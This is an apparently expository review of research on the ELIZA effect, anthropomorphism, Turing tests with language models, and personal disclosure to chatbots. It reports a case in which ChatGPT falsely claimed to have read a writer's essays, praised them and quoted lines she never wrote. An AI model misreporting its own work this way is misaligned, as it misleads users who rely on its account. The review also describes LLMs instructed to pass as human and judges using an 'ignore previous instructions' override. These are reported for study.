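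Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) studied what people gain from confiding. According to Ho in *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* (Public Health Post), existing theory did not settle whether telling a chatbot about one's feelings would be better than, worse than or no different from telling a person. The researchers had 98 people chat online with a partner described as either a chatbot or a person. A human wrote the replies in both cases, so only the description differed. Some participants talked about their feelings and others about facts.

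*Replika in the Metaverse* quotes the finding that people who confided in a supposed chatbot "experienced as many emotional, relational and psychological benefits" as those who confided in a supposed person. CASA predicts this equality. People benefited more from disclosing feelings than facts.

But 98 people are too few to establish that two conditions are equal. With about 50 people in each group, the study was likely to detect only a difference larger than half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a modest advantage for human partners. Because humans wrote the replies, the study also did not measure how much good the chatbots of 2018 could do. It shows that people can benefit from a partner labeled a "chatbot" when the replies are as good as a person's.

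### Who sees a mind in a machine

CASA was meant to apply to everyone, so it doesn't explain why one person treats a program as a companion and another as a tool. *On Seeing Human* (2007), by Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, proposes that three factors determine how much people anthropomorphise.

The theory's first factor is elicited agent knowledge, the knowledge that comes to mind. People know far more about being human than about being anything else, so they reason from human experience by default, especially when a thing looks or acts like a person. They correct this if they have better knowledge of how the thing works and make the effort to use it. The second factor is effectance motivation, the wish to predict and control one's surroundings. Treating an erratic machine as though it had intentions makes its behaviour seem less arbitrary. The third is sociality motivation,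 the need for company. The theory predicts that lonely people will see more humanity in machines because they have a greater need for company.

Alibi's *My Old Girlfriend Eliza* quotes Turkle's observation from her fieldwork that people protected their relationship with ELIZA by avoiding anything that would provoke "a predictable response". Prediction also helps explain this behavior, because people can explain a program whose next line is obvious without supposing that it has a mind.

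Experiments have also supported this part of the theory. Waytz and colleagues (2010) found that people anthropomorphised more when a machine seemed unpredictable and when they had an incentive to master its behaviour. The evidence on loneliness is reasonably good too. Jennifer Bartz and colleagues (2016) confirmed an earlier finding that lonelier people anthropomorphise more, and showed that reminding people of a close relationship reduced the tendency. However, anxiety about whether others can be relied on predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. Someone who has many friends but fears losing them might therefore be more inclined to see a mind in a chatbot than someone content to be alone.

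The evidence on how knowledge of machines affects social responses is less consistent. If experience with computers replaces assumptions drawn from dealing with people with more accurate ones, people should respond to computers less socially over time, as Heyselaar's participants may have done. But the children who had just seen Cog's program immediately went back to treating it as a playmate. Knowing how a machine works may have little influence unless people keep it in mind while they use the machine.

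The theory concerns anthropomorphism, not disclosure. A lonely person may be more inclined to see a mind in a chatbot and may also have fewer people to talk to. Lonely users could therefore be more likely both to attribute a mind to a chatbot and to confide in it, even if the attribution had no effect on the confiding. Researchers who find the two together in a survey would have to control for loneliness before concluding that one causes the other.

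### When a machine becomes more humanlike

If a designer gives a plain text program a face, a name and a friendly manner, CASA predicts that people will apply more of their social habits to it. They should be more willing to reciprocate its disclosures, but also more polite and more careful about the impression they make. The three-factor theory predicts more anthropomorphism, particularly among lonely users. The fear-of-judgement explanation predicts that people will disclose less, because these features bring back the sense of a person who might disapprove.

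The predictions conflict most over shameful facts. Few people fear judgement for naming their favourite film, so under any of these theories a friendlier program could get people to say more about such topics. To find out whether reciprocity or embarrassment has the stronger influence, an experimenter would need to ask about something like drug use or an affair and check the answers against another source.

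The evidence on faces mostly supports the explanation that people disclose less when they fear judgement. *From robots to chatbots*, a review, describes an experiment in which users disclosed less to a counselling chatbot when it had a visual cue, especially if its personality was introverted. That agrees with Lee Sproull's finding that people revealed less to a talking face than to text. The introverted chatbot may also have been less enjoyable to talk to, which would discourage disclosure without making anyone feel judged.

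Moon's computer, by contrast, resembled a person only in how it conducted the conversation. It gave information about itself before asking the user for any, and it became intimate gradually. Well-timed disclosures give people a reason to reply without reminding them, as a face does, that somebody might be watching. The two theories could therefore both be right about different features, and people might reciprocate with little embarrassment if a program conversed well but was obviously a machine. No experiment from this period compared such a program with a humanlike face using the same sensitive questions.

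## 2022–2026: does fluent language make people attribute more understanding?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, making the public familiar with a new kind of program that converses well but is openly a machine. If fluent language by itself leads people to credit a program with understanding, LLMs should produce a much stronger ELIZA effect than ELIZA did.

People credit LLMs with more understanding than they credited ELIZA. But the ELIZA effect is by definition an overestimate, so it has grown only if people's estimates have risen faster than the programs' actual abilities.

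### What the mistake now consists in

Users who thought ELIZA understood their problem were always wrong, but users who think the same of an LLM are often right. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had long been open. Some of the proofs were written in a form that software can check step by step, and the software rejects any step that does not follow, however plausible it sounds.

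Weizenbaum held that understanding is relative to a purpose. By that standard, a system that proves a conjecture has understood it well enough to settle it, even if one denies that it understands mathematics as a mathematician does. It also passes his stricter test of drawing valid conclusions from what someone tells it.

Everyday competence is easier to misjudge because no proof checker can verify it. Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić discuss two cases in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. In the first, the journalist Ezra Klein needed a camp for his children on two odd days. GPT-5 found almost a dozen, all of them real, and he enrolled his children in one.

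In the second case, in 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. She asked how it would know which were strongest, and it replied that it would read them as an editor or agent would. She gave it a link to an essay, and it called the essay "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text. When she asked whether it was really reading her work, it said yes and quoted lines she had not written. It later said that it could not open some of the links, but still falsely implied that it had read the others.

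Guinzburg could correctly have thought that an LLM can comment usefully on an essay when given the text. But she had not pasted in the essays, and she mistakenly thought ChatGPT had read them. She could not have detected this from the style of the replies, because ChatGPT's praise was equally fluent with or without a text. A modern user who understands what a program can do can therefore still be wrong about whether it has done it in a particular case.

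The source of the mistake has changed too. ELIZA mostly asked questions, and users supplied the insight behind them, whereas ChatGPT stated that it had read every word. Hofstadter's definition describes people who read too much into strings of symbols, but anyone who took ChatGPT's sentences at face value would have been misled. Stone and Stojnić still call this the ELIZA effect, because the plain meaning of the replies encourages users to misunderstand the program. It is also close to ordinary misinformation, for which the reader is much less to blame.

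An LLM may correctly work out from a few messages that someone is grieving, but this competence doesn't show that it feels any concern for them or that the conversation will stay private. Kwesi and colleagues' participants, who thought medical privacy rules covered their chats, would have been just as wrong with a more capable model.

### Whether a chatbot's words mean anything

Some philosophers think users make a more basic mistake by treating a chatbot's output as language at all. On an influential view that goes back to Paul Grice, words have meaning in use because a speaker intends to communicate something with them. If chatbots have no such intentions, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" on a chatbot's screen only resembles an English sentence, and a user who learns something from it has supplied the meaning, much as Garfinkel's participants did with random answers.

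Stone and Stojnić disagree. They argue that the sentence has its ordinary meaning, and is true, because of the conventions of English, regardless of what produced it. Others who defend this conclusion have proposed rebuilding the theory of meaning so that it no longer centres on human minds. Stone and Stojnić think this is unnecessary, because people's words keep their meaning even when they differ from what the speaker had in mind. Their most persuasive evidence is that critics who complain that ChatGPT invented quotations or flattered Guinzburg must already have understood its output as claims about her essays, since a meaningless string can't be false.

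On this view, meaning is "a low bar", and clearing it implies nothing about a mind. The argument separates understanding a chatbot's sentence from inferring a mind behind it, which users tend to do together. A user is right to read "I am actually reading them" as an English sentence, but may well be wrong to conclude that something has read the essays. The same reasoning seems to apply to ELIZA, whose question "Who in particular are you thinking of" was also good English. Meaningful output therefore does not distinguish an LLM from ELIZA.

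By contrast, Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University, who has written about communication between people and machines since the 1980s, argues that the important differences between people and computers have survived every change of technique since ELIZA. In *Why Computers Still Can't Chat* (2026), she returns to Weizenbaum's reflections on ELIZA's limits. She says people make themselves intelligible to one another jointly, by dealing with whatever comes up in a world they share, and that this capacity cannot be translated into the digital input computation needs. She aims to demystify how computers work, without belittling what they can do, and to draw attention to the people and economic interests responsible for their effects.

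Suchman could accept that a chatbot's sentence about Madrid is true and still deny that the chatbot is conversing. Her argument has little bearing on mathematical proofs, which do not depend on a shared situation, and matters most when people confide in a chatbot. A friend who hears about a failing marriage may know the spouse, notice a hesitation and be affected by the results of any advice, whereas a chatbot has only what the user has typed or uploaded.

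A chatbot does not know the user's spouse, but neither does a volunteer on a telephone helpline, and we would not normally say that the volunteer cannot understand the caller. Longer memory and better sensors will reduce the chatbot's problem if it is a shortage of information, but not if Suchman is right that something else is missing. Surveys of users cannot decide between these views, since both predict that many users will feel understood.

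### Two people who saw a mind

In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that the company's LLM LaMDA was conscious. He also sought legal representation for its interests, according to *Three frameworks for AI mentality*. Before Google fired him, he released transcripts in which LaMDA described itself as aware of its existence and as feeling "happy or sad at times". Few if any experts agreed with him.

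Lemoine had far more technical knowledge than most users and knew that LaMDA was a program, so neither simple ignorance nor mistaking it for a person explains his belief. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, he was impressed by its apparent ability to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. But LaMDA had learned from text written by people, who constantly describe their feelings, so it would probably have produced similar sentences whether or not it had feelings.

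In *If a machine can make jokes and write poetry*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins (2026) describes talking with Claude over nearly two days. He had it write sonnets on the Forth Bridge, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a test question for a machine. He then gave it a novel he was writing and found its understanding so subtle that he exclaimed, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!"

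That sentence moves from a judgement about understanding to one about consciousness. Claude may well have understood the novel, in the sense that its comments fitted the text, which anyone with both could check. Whether it is conscious is a separate question, as Dawkins knows. He considers the possibility of a "competent zombie", a being that can do everything a conscious one can but experiences nothing, and asks why evolution did not produce such beings instead. Two of his answers are that consciousness might be a by-product that contributes nothing, and that there might be both a conscious and an unconscious way of being competent. If either is right, Claude's competence is not good evidence that it is conscious.

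In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, the science writer James Gleick argues that Dawkins has succumbed to the ELIZA effect, which Gleick calls a delusion. He focuses on a reply Dawkins quotes, in which Claude alluded to Thomas Nagel's essay on what it is like to be a bat. Gleick points out that the essay was no doubt in the training data, so an apt allusion to it requires no inner life. This is a good reason not to treat the reply as evidence that Claude has experiences, but it isn't evidence that Claude has none, because the reply could have been the same either way. In *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the mockery of Dawkins, which included claims that he had developed "AI psychosis".

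A more systematic assessment gives some support to both sides. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* combines 13 views of what consciousness requires with 206 properties that a system might have, such as being made of carbon compounds or maintaining a representation of itself. Experts estimated how likely each system was to have each property, and the model used their estimates to calculate how much to raise or lower the probability of consciousness on each view. The evidence was against consciousness in the LLMs of 2024, though not decisively, and much more strongly against it in ELIZA.

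These results depend on which views the model includes and how it weights them, and the weights come from a small pilot survey of experts. The general approach also allows some informal views, including the view that a system is conscious if it seems like a person when one interacts with it. Someone who holds that view treats the impression behind the ELIZA effect as evidence of consciousness, so they can't use that view to check whether the impression is mistaken. Still, it is reasonable to think that attributing experience to ELIZA is plainly an error and that attributing it to an LLM is probably one.

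Dawkins writes in his essay that if he had something shameful to confess, he would feel "almost exactly" the same embarrassment in front of Claude as in front of a human friend. By contrast, the participant with muscular dystrophy in Taheri and colleagues' study reported disclosing everything to the assistant because it was a robot without feelings. Dawkins's remark illustrates how seeing a mind in a chatbot could make someone more guarded, but he was only imagining a confession, and two people's remarks cannot establish a pattern.

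He also behaved much like the participants in Nass's politeness experiment, though unlike them he readily admits it. He worried that too many questions would try Claude's patience, and he kept any doubts about its consciousness to himself for fear of hurting its feelings.

### How many people attribute experience

*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites a survey in which most US participants, like Dawkins, attributed at least some conscious experience to LLMs. Participants who were more familiar with AI systems attributed more.

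"At least some" consciousness can cover a wide range of views. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, which asks the question in a typical way, participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100 (clearly some). If the researcher counts every answer above 1 as attributing some consciousness, that includes someone who picks 10, who may only be acknowledging that nobody can be certain. The *Digital Consciousness Model* paper says more cautiously that a substantial minority of both experts and casual observers find it plausible that AI systems are conscious now or could be soon. In the same population, a large majority could decline to rule out consciousness while only a minority take it seriously.

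In the same questionnaire, participants also rated 20 specific mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as planning, memory and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as fear, guilt and relief. Studies of LLMs need separate ratings because a high score for reasoning may now be accurate, while a high score for guilt probably isn't. A single question about how humanlike a chatbot is would mix the two.

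The finding about familiarity fits poorly with Weizenbaum's 1962 explanation that programs impress people who do not know how they work, which implies that experience should reduce the attributions. But people can use a chatbot often without knowing how it works, and the causation could also run the other way, since people who find chatbots lifelike may use them more.

Self-reflection and emotion may impress people more than fluency or knowledge. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which people's impressions of consciousness in an LLM's dialogue depended more on whether it reflected on its own thinking and expressed emotion than on how much it seemed to know. The same cue could make a chatbot seem more conscious to some respondents and less conscious to others. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* also lists autobiographical references as an influential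 cue, and gives "I might be wrong" as an example of self-reflection.

A text can be fluent without containing any of these cues. An encyclopedia article, for example, is grammatical and on topic but contains no expressions of self-doubt. Developers who want their chatbots to be honest about uncertainty therefore face a difficulty, because a sentence like "I might be wrong" may correct a user's trust in one answer while strengthening the impression that the chatbot is somebody. Claude began the reply that Dawkins quotes by saying that it did not know with any certainty whether it had an inner life. This was arguably the most accurate thing it could have said, but it did not dissuade him.

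### ELIZA against the language models

Surveys cannot show how much of an impression comes from fluency, because respondents have all encountered roughly the same chatbots. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran Turing tests that included both ELIZA and LLMs. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and tries to tell people from machines.

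*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes an early version of the experiment, in which each judge talked to a single partner for five minutes. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and actual humans 67%. They rejected a third of the real people, which shows that the task makes judges suspicious. With no second partner for comparison, they also had to rely on their own idea of how people type.

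The later version is closer to Turing's own proposal. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) first reported the five-minute results, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a longer test. Each judge used a split screen to chat with a person and a program at the same time, then chose which was the person. A judge who guessed at random would pick the program half the time. The researchers ran the test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, and analysed 1,023 games.

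All the LLMs were instructed to convince the judge that they were human. Some were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges chose the program as the human. The 15-minute figures come from *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026).

| Program | Persona | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online participants, 5 minutes | Online participants, 15 minutes |
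|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | yes | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | no | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| ELIZA | no | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | no | 17% | 25% | not tested |

The bottom two rows are the most informative about fluency. GPT-4o writes grammatical, relevant prose on almost any subject, while ELIZA often gets even the grammar wrong, but judges chose GPT-4o as the human slightly less often than they chose ELIZA. At least in this setting, much better grammar and relevance did not make people more likely to believe that a human was typing.

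The result for GPT-4.5 without a persona is less clear. Jones and Bergen report that it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants, but it scored higher in both, and the groups were small. Across the two groups, judges chose GPT-4.5 in 50 of 141 games (36%) and ELIZA in 31 of 133 (23%). A gap that large would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance, though this estimate is rough because the same judges played several games. A modest gain from ELIZA to a plain GPT-4.5 is therefore a safer conclusion than no gain.

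The persona made a much bigger difference, roughly doubling GPT-4.5's overall score from 36% to 73%, even though the underlying model's knowledge and command of English were the same. It mainly changed how human the style was, which is one part of fluency. It may even have made the grammar worse, since slang and careless typing suit the character. Bergen said the models "have the ability to appear human-like" but were not as good at working out what that would take.

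The judges' explanations fit this. They most often cited style (27%), such as a typo, and how the conversation flowed (23%). Most judges made small talk or asked about opinions and feelings, and only 12% of games included questions testing knowledge or reasoning. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, perhaps because LLMs have learned from many descriptions of them. Typing nonsense or telling the partner to ignore its previous instructions worked best, but few judges tried either.

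Extra time helped judges a little. Among online participants, LLaMa-3.1's score with the persona fell from 65% in five-minute games to 56% in fifteen-minute games, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. The two lengths had different judges, so the comparison is rough. But within the five-minute games with ELIZA, judges were less accurate when the game lasted longer. They could end those games early, and those who had recognised the program probably saw no reason to continue.

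The result does not seem to depend on English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finland. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges' final verdicts in 36 games were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The judges evidently found the task difficult, though with so few games their true ability could be moderately better than guessing.

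None of these tests measures how much understanding people attribute to their partner. A judge may decide that a partner is a machine because it seems to understand everything perfectly. Some of Jones and Bergen's judges reasoned this way, choosing a partner as human because it did not know something "that any AI should know". Bergen told UC San Diego's news service, in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness" and no longer intelligence. In 1966 evidence of understanding was also evidence of a person, but by 2025 a polished and knowledgeable answer had become a reason to suspect a machine. An LLM's fluency might therefore lead people to attribute more understanding to it while making them less likely to believe it is human, and the Turing test would measure only the second effect.

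### What people hear about the program

Some of what people believe about chatbots comes from how they are described rather than from the chatbots' own language. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, with 470 US adults who had no special knowledge of AI. Each person watched one of three videos, or none, and then rated the extent to which LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

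The three videos each lasted less than five minutes and shared an introduction, a conclusion, a narrator and an explanation of how LLMs learn from data. They differed in one section, which explained the mechanism that produces the text, listed the tasks LLMs are good for, or presented LLMs as potential companions with agency and intentions. The researchers based the three versions on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its physical workings, by its purpose and by its supposed beliefs and goals.

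People who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacity to LLMs than those in the other groups did. The other two videos affected trust in LLMs and general feelings about them, but not these attributions. So explaining how LLMs work did not make people see less of a mind in them, which recalls the children who met the robot Cog. A follow-up with 604 people nine months later produced the same pattern, and the video about mechanism also made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. Knowing how a program works may protect people from some of its errors without changing how much of a mind they attribute to it.

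Part of the effect may come from participants repeating what they had just heard. The video described LLMs as having intentions, and minutes later the researchers asked whether LLMs have intentions. Even so, the experiment shows that attributions can rise without any change in the program's fluency. A rise in attributions across surveys over the years could therefore reflect advertising and news coverage as well as better models.

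Subtler differences in wording seem to matter less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave people seven or eight pages of articles about either LLMs or recommendation systems, which suggest products and videos. Half of these participants read a version that used human terms, saying for example that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half read a version that referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them". Another group read unedited articles on the dangers of AI. The sample after exclusions was 815 people.

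Reading the articles about danger changed people's views substantially in a single session, but the choice between human and mechanical wording had little or no effect. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit no effect with how well they fit an effect. A Bayes factor can be inconclusive, but it can also provide evidence that there is no effect, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find one. The researchers leave open the possibility that small effects could accumulate over months of exposure.

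The experiment is weaker evidence about the ELIZA effect than its title suggests. Its survey covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, whether AI will replace workers, whether safety testing is effective and whether AI is good for society, but not whether an LLM understands or feels anything. A participant could form a stronger impression of a mind from the human wording and still give the same answers about jobs and safety testing.

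This probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Chen and colleagues' results. Chen and colleagues showed participants a video that made explicit claims about mental capacities, then asked directly about those capacities. Hou and colleagues gave participants articles that differed in wording but not in their claims, then asked about policy and society. Both results are compatible with people being influenced more by what a text asserts about AI than by its choice of verbs.

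A label can also matter, even without an explanation. In the experiments on closeness mentioned at the start, people felt closer to AI partners than to human ones only when the researchers labelled the AI as human. An AI label thus appears to reduce the closeness that the same words would otherwise create. This makes it less likely that fluent language overrides people's judgement regardless of what they know. But closeness is different from attributed understanding, since a person may accept that a program has understood their situation exactly without feeling any closer to it.

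### Isolating fluency

None of these experiments varied fluency while keeping everything else the same, which is hard to do. Developers usually make a model more fluent by making it better in general, so the more fluent model also gives more accurate answers. Users who credit it with more understanding may have noticed that it is better. Instructing a model to write casually can also make its text seem warmer. Memory is hard to separate from fluency too, because a reply that refers to something the user mentioned ten minutes ago is more relevant, and relevance is part of fluency.

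Weizenbaum suggested a way to test the effect of fluency in 1966, when he asked how one might degrade ELIZA's replies step by step. LLMs make this much easier because they can express the same content well or badly. For each message from a participant, one model could write a short plan for the reply, listing the facts to mention and the question to ask. A second model would turn the plan into either polished prose or clumsy, ungrammatical sentences of the same length. Both versions would have the same content, so they would not differ in competence.

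The experimenter would also need to vary the plan. For half of the participants, the model would base it on what the person had actually written. For the other half it would see only the general topic, such as trouble at work, and would produce remarks that suit almost anyone with that trouble. This gives four groups:

| | Plan based on the person's message | Plan based on the topic alone |
|---|---|---|
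| Polished wording | fluent and responsive | fluent but generic |
| Clumsy wording | awkward but responsive | awkward and generic |

All participants would know that they were talking to a program. The replies would contain no sympathy, expressions of doubt or claims about the program's own experience, and nothing would carry over from earlier conversations. Before starting, the experimenter would have to check that readers could get the same information from the clumsy sentences as from the polished ones. Otherwise the replies would differ in content as well as fluency.

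The most important comparison is between the two groups that receive generic replies. If people in the polished group rate the program as understanding them better than people in the clumsy group do, good prose has made them overestimate it, because the replies in both groups reflect no understanding of the individual. If polished wording raises ratings only when the replies are responsive, people are using fluency more sensibly, as a sign of something that is really there. About 350 participants in total would give the experiment a good chance of detecting an average wording effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but showing that the effect differs between responsive and generic replies would take considerably more.

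A betting task could measure how large the overestimate is, which ratings alone would not reveal. After the conversation, participants could bet small sums on whether the program would correctly answer particular questions about what they had told it, such as which of two colleagues had upset them more. The program would then answer the questions, and the difference between the success rate participants bet on and the real one would measure the ELIZA effect directly, at least for competence. Feeling and concern would need separate ratings, because those judgments can't be checked against correct answers. The experimenter could also ask whether participants felt understood, since people might feel this strongly after a polished reply and still bet against the program.

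## 2023–2026: what people tell chatbots and what makes them tell more

Researchers can measure what people tell chatbots more easily than how much understanding people attribute to chatbots, because conversations leave a written record. Since 2023 they have analysed millions of real conversations with LLMs, mostly with software. Users often reveal personal information, usually while asking for practical help. Conversations about emotional problems are a small share of the total.

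### An early benchmark

One of the first large analyses, *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), used 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million. WildChat's creators had offered free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to share their conversations. The researchers included only one conversation from each internet address so that a few heavy users could not dominate the sample.

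The researchers searched for personal information in two ways. A commercial program flagged identifying details, such as names and email addresses, and found some in over 70% of the conversations. GPT-4 then labelled topics that could embarrass or harm someone even without a name attached, such as drug use or sexual preferences, and found them in almost 15%. One user felt lonely because their parents were divorcing. Another asked whether it was wrong to stop texting a girlfriend who had posted a video with another boy.

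The 70% figure is much too high as an estimate of self-disclosure. The program also flagged the names of organisations and fictional characters, and much of WildChat consists of requests for stories, many of them erotic or based on television series. Software cannot easily distinguish an invented person's name in a story from that of the user's neighbour. The program also mistook some computer code for web addresses. Even correct detections often concerned someone else. For example, 48% of translation requests contained identifying details, but a person who wants a letter translated may be revealing only what the sender wrote.

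The 15% figure is closer to what most people mean by telling a chatbot something private. When the researchers checked samples of GPT-4's topic labels by hand, about 87% were right. But the labels identified topics, not whether users said anything about themselves. For example, a request for an erotic story may reveal the user's tastes even though the user has not described them.

WildChat's users were also unusual. They knew that others would see their conversations, which should have made cautious people hold back. But the service required no account and hid their IP addresses from OpenAI, so it may have attracted people who wanted to write things that could get them banned from ChatGPT. Nobody knows which of these opposing biases is larger.

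### Three hundred donated histories

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations that people had before they knew researchers would read them. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The researchers recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each of them $5 for a copy of their past conversations. About half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. The histories go back to December 2022 and contain about 825,000 exchanges, each a user's message and ChatGPT's reply.

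The researchers used GPT-4o to label whether each user message contained personal data as European law defines it. The definition covers names, contact details and facts about a person's background or finances, and more sensitive matters such as health, religion and sexual orientation. They also used GPT-4o to label whether the user was treating ChatGPT as an advisor, an assistant or a companion. When the researchers labelled 50 conversations themselves, GPT-4o's labels matched theirs 79% of the time for personal data and 72% for the user's relationship with ChatGPT.

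| Part of the donated histories | Share containing personal data |
|---|---|
| All conversations | 35% |
| Conversations about health | 51% |
| Conversations about mental health | over 50% |
| Conversations about job searches or drafting emails | over 50% |
| All exchanges | 22% |
| Exchanges with ChatGPT as a companion | over 35% |
| Exchanges with ChatGPT as an advisor or assistant | 18–20% |

People revealed personal data about as often when asking for help with a job application as when discussing their mental health. The most common kinds of data were locations, facts about family or friends, health, business matters, and personal views and feelings, in that order, though the differences were small.

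Users disclosed personal data nearly twice as often when they used ChatGPT as a companion as when they used it for other purposes, but companion exchanges made up only 14% of the total. A calculation from these figures suggests that companion exchanges made up a little under a quarter of all exchanges with personal data. The rest came from people asking for advice or giving ChatGPT a task.

The higher rate for companions also does not show that companionship causes disclosure. GPT-4o inferred the relationship from the same text it searched for personal data, so a message about a painful divorce could count both as a disclosure and as a sign of companionship. Role play was the most common topic of companion conversations, at 43%, and some of its personal details may have belonged to characters.

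The donors were not typical users either. They needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days to take part, which excluded occasional ChatGPT users and probably makes the figures too high for ordinary users. People with something to hide may also have refused to sell their histories for $5, which would make the figures too low.

### Why disclosure rose

In 2023, between 60% and 70% of the active donors revealed some personal data in a given month. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share rose steadily to over 90%, and each donor revealed a wider range of information. Karnam and colleagues suggest this may reflect growing trust.

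The increase in disclosure may have more ordinary explanations. Someone who sends more messages in a month has more chances to reveal something, without being more trusting. The donors also changed what they used ChatGPT for. Conversations with GPT-4o were 52% less likely than those with GPT-3.5 to be about programming, 33% more likely to be about health and 19% more likely to be about mental health. People reveal more when they ask about a rash than when they ask about a bug in their code, so a change of topic would increase disclosure even if nobody became more open about any one topic.

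The histories offer a rough test of whether people started treating ChatGPT more like a person. Researchers used GPT-4o to find signs of this in users' messages, such as greetings, slang, "please" or calling the program "you". These signs appeared in 20–30% of exchanges throughout the period, with no clear increase. The share of ChatGPT's replies with humanlike language, such as "I am glad", rose from about 30% in mid-2024 to around 60%. Disclosure therefore rose without a matching rise in the signs from users. This is weak evidence against the ELIZA effect as the cause, because most of the signs were the word "you", which people can use without thinking a program understands them.

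Users revealed personal data in 26% of exchanges in which ChatGPT used humanlike language and in 20% of those in which it did not. The humanlike replies may have encouraged people to disclose, but the disclosures may instead have prompted the replies, since the user's message came first in each exchange. A reply such as "I am so sorry you are going through this" is usually a response to a disclosure. Researchers would have to look at the user's next message to find out whether sympathy leads to more disclosure.

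ChatGPT also began to ask users for more information. Before GPT-4o, users followed a suggestion from ChatGPT, or gave it information it had requested, in about 11% of conversations. Afterwards the share approached 50%. About 60% of these conversations contained personal data, compared with about 40% of those in which users ignored its suggestions. Part of this difference follows from the definition, since a user who answers a question about their symptoms is both giving requested information and revealing personal data. But it is also plausible that people tell chatbots more just because chatbots ask more questions.

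### What a conversation reveals without saying it

Counts of disclosures leave out what a reader can infer from a conversation. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, measured this with 240 simulated conversations. They took profiles of real people from a US health survey and had Claude play each person in a chat about a difficult period in their life. A GPT model played the chatbot without seeing the profile. GPT then read the conversation and tried to infer 21 facts about the person, with up to three guesses for each.

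The researchers used simulations because they needed to know the right answers, and asking real patients for their conversations and medical details would have created the privacy risk they were studying. The researchers told Claude to be brief and to treat personal information as private. Even so, GPT correctly inferred 33% of the average profile with its first guesses and 41% when any of its three guesses counted. In the most revealing case, it recovered 15 of the 21 facts, which described a married 43-year-old woman who had a master's degree and a child at home, worked in a hospital, and had anxiety and depression.

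Facts that are easy to guess inflate the total. One of the 21 was a person's level of distress, which had only three possible values, so three guesses were almost bound to include the right one. Longer conversations revealed only slightly more than short ones, and people with severe distress revealed no more than people with little. The researchers had set up every conversation as a mental health chat, which makes it less striking that 239 of the 240 exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health.

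Wang and colleagues checked whether the simulations were realistic by comparing them with transcripts of real counselling sessions. GPT found evidence of about nine of the 21 facts in each, but not the same ones. It could infer how depressed someone was in 86% of the simulations but only 27% of the real sessions, and a person's sex in 25% of the simulations but 86% of the real sessions, because real people mention such things in passing. The simulated patients talked more about their symptoms and less about the rest of their lives than real clients did. The real clients were talking to human counsellors, so the comparison doesn't establish how much real users tell a chatbot.

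The study is therefore better evidence of what LLMs can infer than of what people disclose. It shows why counting explicit statements understates what users reveal. A person who avoids naming an illness may still describe its effects clearly enough for a model to identify it, and few people are likely to consider this when deciding what to type.

### How common emotional use is

Chatbot companies have much larger samples than outside researchers, and they find that emotional conversations are a small part of chatbot use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify about 1.1 million messages, each from a different conversation. Six of the seven researchers worked at OpenAI. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a similar method on conversations from about 639,000 users in March and April 2026.

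| Product and period | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024–2025 | Messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| ChatGPT, 2024–2025 | Messages for games and role play | 0.4% |
| ChatGPT, 2024–2025 | Messages expressing views or feelings without asking for anything | 11% |
| Claude, 2025 | Conversations motivated by emotional or psychological needs | 2.9% |
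| Claude, 2026 | Conversations asking what to do in one's personal life | about 6% |

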